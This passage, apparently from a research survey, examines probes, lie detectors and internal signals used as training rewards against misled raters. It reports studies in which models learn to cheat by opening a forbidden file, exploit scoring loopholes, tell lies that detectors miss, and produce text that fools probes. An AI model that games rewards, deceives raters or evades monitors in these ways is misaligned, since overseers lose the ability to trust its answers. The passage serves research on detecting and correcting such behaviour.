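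The text-only baseline can be strong. When Villuri and colleagues showed the small model only the conclusions, a probe still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the full problem. Many of the false conclusions were implausible. On conclusions made false by swapping the roles of two things, the score fell to 0.592 without the premises but was still 0.915 with them. When they had models write conclusions instead of checking them, ten features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model. Misleading arguments and programs can also have a recognisable style, so a testbed that uses them needs this baseline.

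The experimenter should hold out whole stories in a reading comprehension testbed, because several questions share each text, and whole problems in a programming testbed. It also makes sense to hold out one cause of rater error, such as selective quotation, to test whether the probe works on a kind of mistake that was absent when the experimenter chose its settings.

All four controls guard against false successes. Explaining a failure like the probe's on misleading programs requires a ceiling probe fitted to gold labels instead. The frozen probe is especially useful when the conditions are successive stages of training, including training that rewards the model for scoring high on the probe.

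## Using the internal signal as a training reward

These controls all test a probe on a fixed set of answers. If a developer uses the probe's score as a reward, training changes the model's answers and activations, so a probe that was right where the raters were wrong may become inaccurate.

### Why accuracy on a fixed dataset isn't enough

In reinforcement learning, developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The best result under that penalty has a known form, which Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use to analyse what models learn from rewards:

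π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to question x, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model almost always gets a certain question wrong, and a probe gives a score of 1 to right answers but also to one rare kind of wrong answer. With β = 0.2, training would change the mix of answers like this:

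| Answer | Probe's score | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1% | 27% |
| Wrong in the usual way | 0 | 97% | 18% |
| Wrong in the rare way | 1 | 2% | 55% |

The probe classified 98% of the answers correctly before training but only 45% afterwards, although the probe hadn't changed. Training with the probe as the reward raised the share of right answers from 1% to 27%, but the probe classified 82% as right.

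The kind of mistake a monitor makes therefore matters more than the number of mistakes. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small Qwen model on programming problems whose scoring had a loophole, and penalised answers that a monitor flagged as cheating. Some monitors were real ones, either probes or language models. Others were artificial and gave the correct verdict except for random mistakes, which a model can't learn to exploit because they follow no pattern. Artificial monitors with accuracies of 70% and 90% prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training.

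A signal can also rank every answer correctly and still train a model very slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to improve a model grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward across the answers the model tends to give. For example, a probe that scores gibberish 0, plausible wrong answers 0.98 and right answers 1 ranks them perfectly, but a model that never writes gibberish gets almost the same reward for every answer. The same probe might work well for a worse model that still writes some gibberish, because its rewards would vary more.

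In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy and calibration of real probes were not enough to predict whether training would succeed, so they also measured the variance of the reward before training. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the opposite case, a reward model that was worse than the best supervised ones at locating errors in solutions but was still competitive as a training reward.

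### The matched-training experiment

To compare rewards directly, an experimenter would train copies of one model, changing only the reward and keeping the questions, algorithm, number of steps and penalty the same. Each reward needs several runs with different random seeds.

| Reward | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Misled raters' labels | How much damage the raters' mistakes do |
| Internal signal | Whether the signal is a better reward than the raters |
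| Both together | Whether the signal adds anything to the ratings |
| Gold labels | The best result that this model and algorithm allow |

The experimenter should turn the raters' labels and the internal signal into rewards in the same way. The raters' labels are used to train a reward model, which then scores new answers, whereas a probe can score new answers directly. To remove this difference, the experimenter can have the probe label the same answers as the raters, train a second reward model on the probe's labels, and test direct scoring separately.

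If the experimenter fits the probe to gold labels for easy questions, the copy trained on ratings should get those labels too. Otherwise the comparison partly measures the value of the extra gold labels. The experimenter should also decide beforehand how to combine the two rewards, for example by averaging them. Training another copy on the ratings plus a random score would show whether any improvement comes from what the probe measures.

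At several points in training, each copy would answer new questions, including many that mislead raters. The experimenter would record how many answers match the gold labels, how many new raters approve without knowing which copy wrote them, and how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. If approval rises while correctness stays the same, the model has learned to persuade people, as in the reading experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. If the probe's score rises and correctness doesn't, the model has learned to produce answers that the probe scores highly.

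### Lie detectors and a simulated rater

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models using both a misled rater and an internal signal. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions to AI assistants, each with background facts, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened with the app's recommendations. According to the background facts, the app recommended unsuitable content to minors, but the false answer is that nothing happened.

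Cundy and Gleave fitted a linear lie detector to a Llama model's activations, using correct labels for 5% of the data. A fixed rule then played the part of the raters. It gave 2 points to a lie that the detector missed, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a lie that the detector flagged. This represents a cheap rater who falls for lies, backed by an expert who checks whatever the detector flags. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the rule preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a flagged lie 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for flagged lies, but a gap of two points implies 12%.)

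When the model learned from scores on answers it generated, more than 85% of its answers were deceptive if the detector had missed many lies. The model became mostly honest if the detector caught more lies, or if training strongly penalized moving away from the starting model. When it learned only from fixed pairs of answers, the deception rate stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

The experiment shows that a sufficiently accurate signal can protect a model from a misled rater, but not whether the signal would have done better alone. Cundy and Gleave also acknowledge that they had no measure of an answer's quality apart from its honesty.

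*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of simulated rater with models of up to 405 billion parameters. When the detector caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest Llama model and 14% from the largest. These figures use a different cut-off from the one in labelling, so they can't be compared directly with the 1% of lies the detector missed during labelling.

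The detector also needed training data similar to the answers it would judge. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on a different dataset and set it to catch 90% of lies, it wrongly flagged over 30% of truthful answers on Qwen models. Each false alarm would either take up an expert's time or penalise an honest answer.

### Correcting a flawed reward

Wong and colleagues ran more of the matched comparison than anyone else. In one of their tasks, a medical chatbot earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. Half of the patients suggest a wrong diagnosis, so the reward resembles the scores of a rater who prefers answers that repeat their own opinion.

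The experiments compared four kinds of training, with ten runs of each: the flawed reward alone, the flawed reward with a penalty from a probe or a language-model judge, the flawed reward with a penalty based on the ground truth, and a reward without the flaw. On the programming task, simple probes and judges gave only limited protection. On the medical task and a biography-writing task, better designs sometimes returned the unwanted behaviour to its level before training. The flawed rewards came from rules, so these experiments had no human raters.

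Bhalla and colleagues altered the labels for 5% of the prompts in a preference dataset so that the preferred answer showed an unwanted trait, such as overconfidence. They then subtracted an internal score s for that trait from the reward, r′ = r − λs, where λ sets the strength of the correction. The trait was much less common than after ordinary training on the altered data. But they already knew which trait to look for, and they measured how often it appeared, not whether the answers were correct.

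In a third case, the reward checked only the final answer, not how the model found it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, gave a Qwen model puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The prompt stated only a range for the target. A file contained the exact number, but the instructions forbade the model to open it. Fel and colleagues subtracted an internal score for cheating from the reward, then tested the trained models on chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file.

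| | Cheating, numbers | Honest solutions, numbers | Cheating, chess | Honest solutions, chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 15% | – | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary training | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Training with the internal score | close to 0% | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 48–71% |

None of the models had trained on chess, so the effect carried over to a new task. Subtracting a score for a random direction in the activations made no difference, which suggests the benefit came from what the internal score measured.

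But this problem was easier than correcting a misled rater. Software can record whether a model opened a file, so examples of cheating are simple to label, unlike wrong answers that fool people. The target was also always the lowest number in the stated range, so a model that learned this pattern could solve the number puzzles "honestly" without the file. That may explain part of the near-perfect score on those puzzles, but not the improvement on chess.

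### The signal as the main reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward a Gemma model for correcting or withdrawing false claims in its own answers. They fitted the probes to verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search. The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims initially, while 35 came from the effect of inserted corrections on the rest of the answer and 13 from the corrections themselves.

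Gemini also graded the results, so the evaluation could miss any mistakes the probes had learned from it. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini's verdicts as the reward would have cost about $344,000 for 300 training steps, compared with $3,800 for the probes. Such costs help explain why studies often lack a comparison copy of the model trained on the best available labels.

Wolf and colleagues had a more independent measure of success. They trained a model to write practice tasks that a second model would solve one to three times in eight attempts, using a probe's prediction of this as the reward. For coding puzzles, the share of suitable tasks rose from 10.1% to 20.0%. They measured this share by having the second model attempt the tasks, so a high probe score alone could not make a task count as suitable. The tasks became less varied when the reward came from a single fixed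 probe.

Neither experiment had a misled rater, and neither did a second one by Fel and colleagues, which used an internal score for harmfulness as the reward for a Mistral model. On a standard test, the harmfulness of the model's answers fell from 0.70 to 0.01, while a model trained on an AI judge's preferences scored 0.25. But the model trained on the internal score answered only 80% of safe requests, compared with 92% for the other model. The two models also used different training algorithms, so the reward may not fully explain the differences.

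The closest comparison with real human labels is in "Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models". Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet for 250,000 episodes each. One assistant's reward model learned from human labels, and the other's learned from labels that the model itself produced by a version of internal coherence maximization. The assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

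That experiment doesn't show which assistant was more often correct, because another reward model scored their answers and could share the human raters' mistakes. The researchers also didn't select questions on which people were known to be wrong, and the signal came from output probabilities, not activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) repeats the design for moral judgements, where people agree even less on what the gold labels should be.

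### Frozen or current activations

The experimenter can take the activations from the model being trained or from a frozen copy of the starting model. With a frozen copy, the model being trained writes an answer, the copy processes the text, and the probe scores the copy's activations. Wolf and colleagues point out that the reward then depends only on the text, so the model being trained can't raise it by changing its own activations.

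Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model doesn't stop the trained model from finding text that the probe misjudges. Cundy and Gleave used the original model's activations, and some of their trained models still told lies that the detector missed. When Fel and colleagues trained for much longer on a frozen harmfulness score, the model wrote moralising passages or repeated refusals, which counted as harmless but were useless. A frozen copy also lacks anything the trained model learns later, and running it takes extra memory and computing power.

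Using the trained model's own activations means the signal reflects what the model has learned, but training may change how those activations represent the truth. The developer can limit this by treating the score as a plain number, so that training only makes some answers more likely than others. The alternative is to let training adjust the activations directly to improve the score. Fel and colleagues found that direct adjustment made the original probe much less reliable, even when the unwanted behaviour stayed rare, while the probe remained largely usable when the score was treated as a plain number.

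Other results are mixed. Wong and colleagues found that probes could become less reliable even when the score was a plain number. Prasad and colleagues trained with a frozen copy, and their reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as they had before training. The tasks and amounts of training differed, so it isn't clear when a plain number is safe enough.

Fel and colleagues could usually recover the lost accuracy by fitting a new linear probe after training. This is possible in a testbed because it has gold labels for the new answers. A developer whose only labels come from misled raters would have to refit the probe to those labels, which could bring the raters' mistakes back into the signal.

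The chess results seem to favour using a frozen scorer, which led to 71% honest solutions, compared with 48–60% when the scores came from the trained model's own activations. But the frozen scorer was a separate Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, so its size may explain the difference. A fair test would use the same starting model for both and keep a second probe out of training to check the first.

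### Which parts exist

| Study | Misled rater | Rewards used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave; Hollinsworth and colleagues | Simulated by a rule | Rater and signal together, with varying detection rates |
| Wong and colleagues | Simulated by a flawed reward | Flawed reward alone, with a signal, with the truth, and without the flaw |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Simulated by planted preferences | Altered labels alone, and with a signal |
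| Fel and colleagues | None | Incomplete check alone, and with a signal; signal as the main reward |
| Prasad and colleagues; Wolf and colleagues | None | Signal, with other checks on the output |
| Wen, Ankner and colleagues | Human labels, with unknown mistakes | Human labels alone; the model's own labels alone |

Researchers have used simulated raters to compare a flawed reward alone, the same reward with a signal added, and a correct reward. None of these studies trained one copy of a model on labels from people known to be misled and a matched copy on an internal signal alone, then measured how often each was correct. They also didn't measure whether people approved of the trained models' wrong answers.

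The human judgements would be a large part of the cost. With four rewards, five points in training, 200 answers at each point and three raters per answer, measuring approval would take 12,000 judgements, or 600 hours at three minutes each. All four copies share a starting point, so measuring approval only at the start and end would take 3,000 judgements, or 150 hours. The raters' labels for training and any repeated runs would add to these totals.
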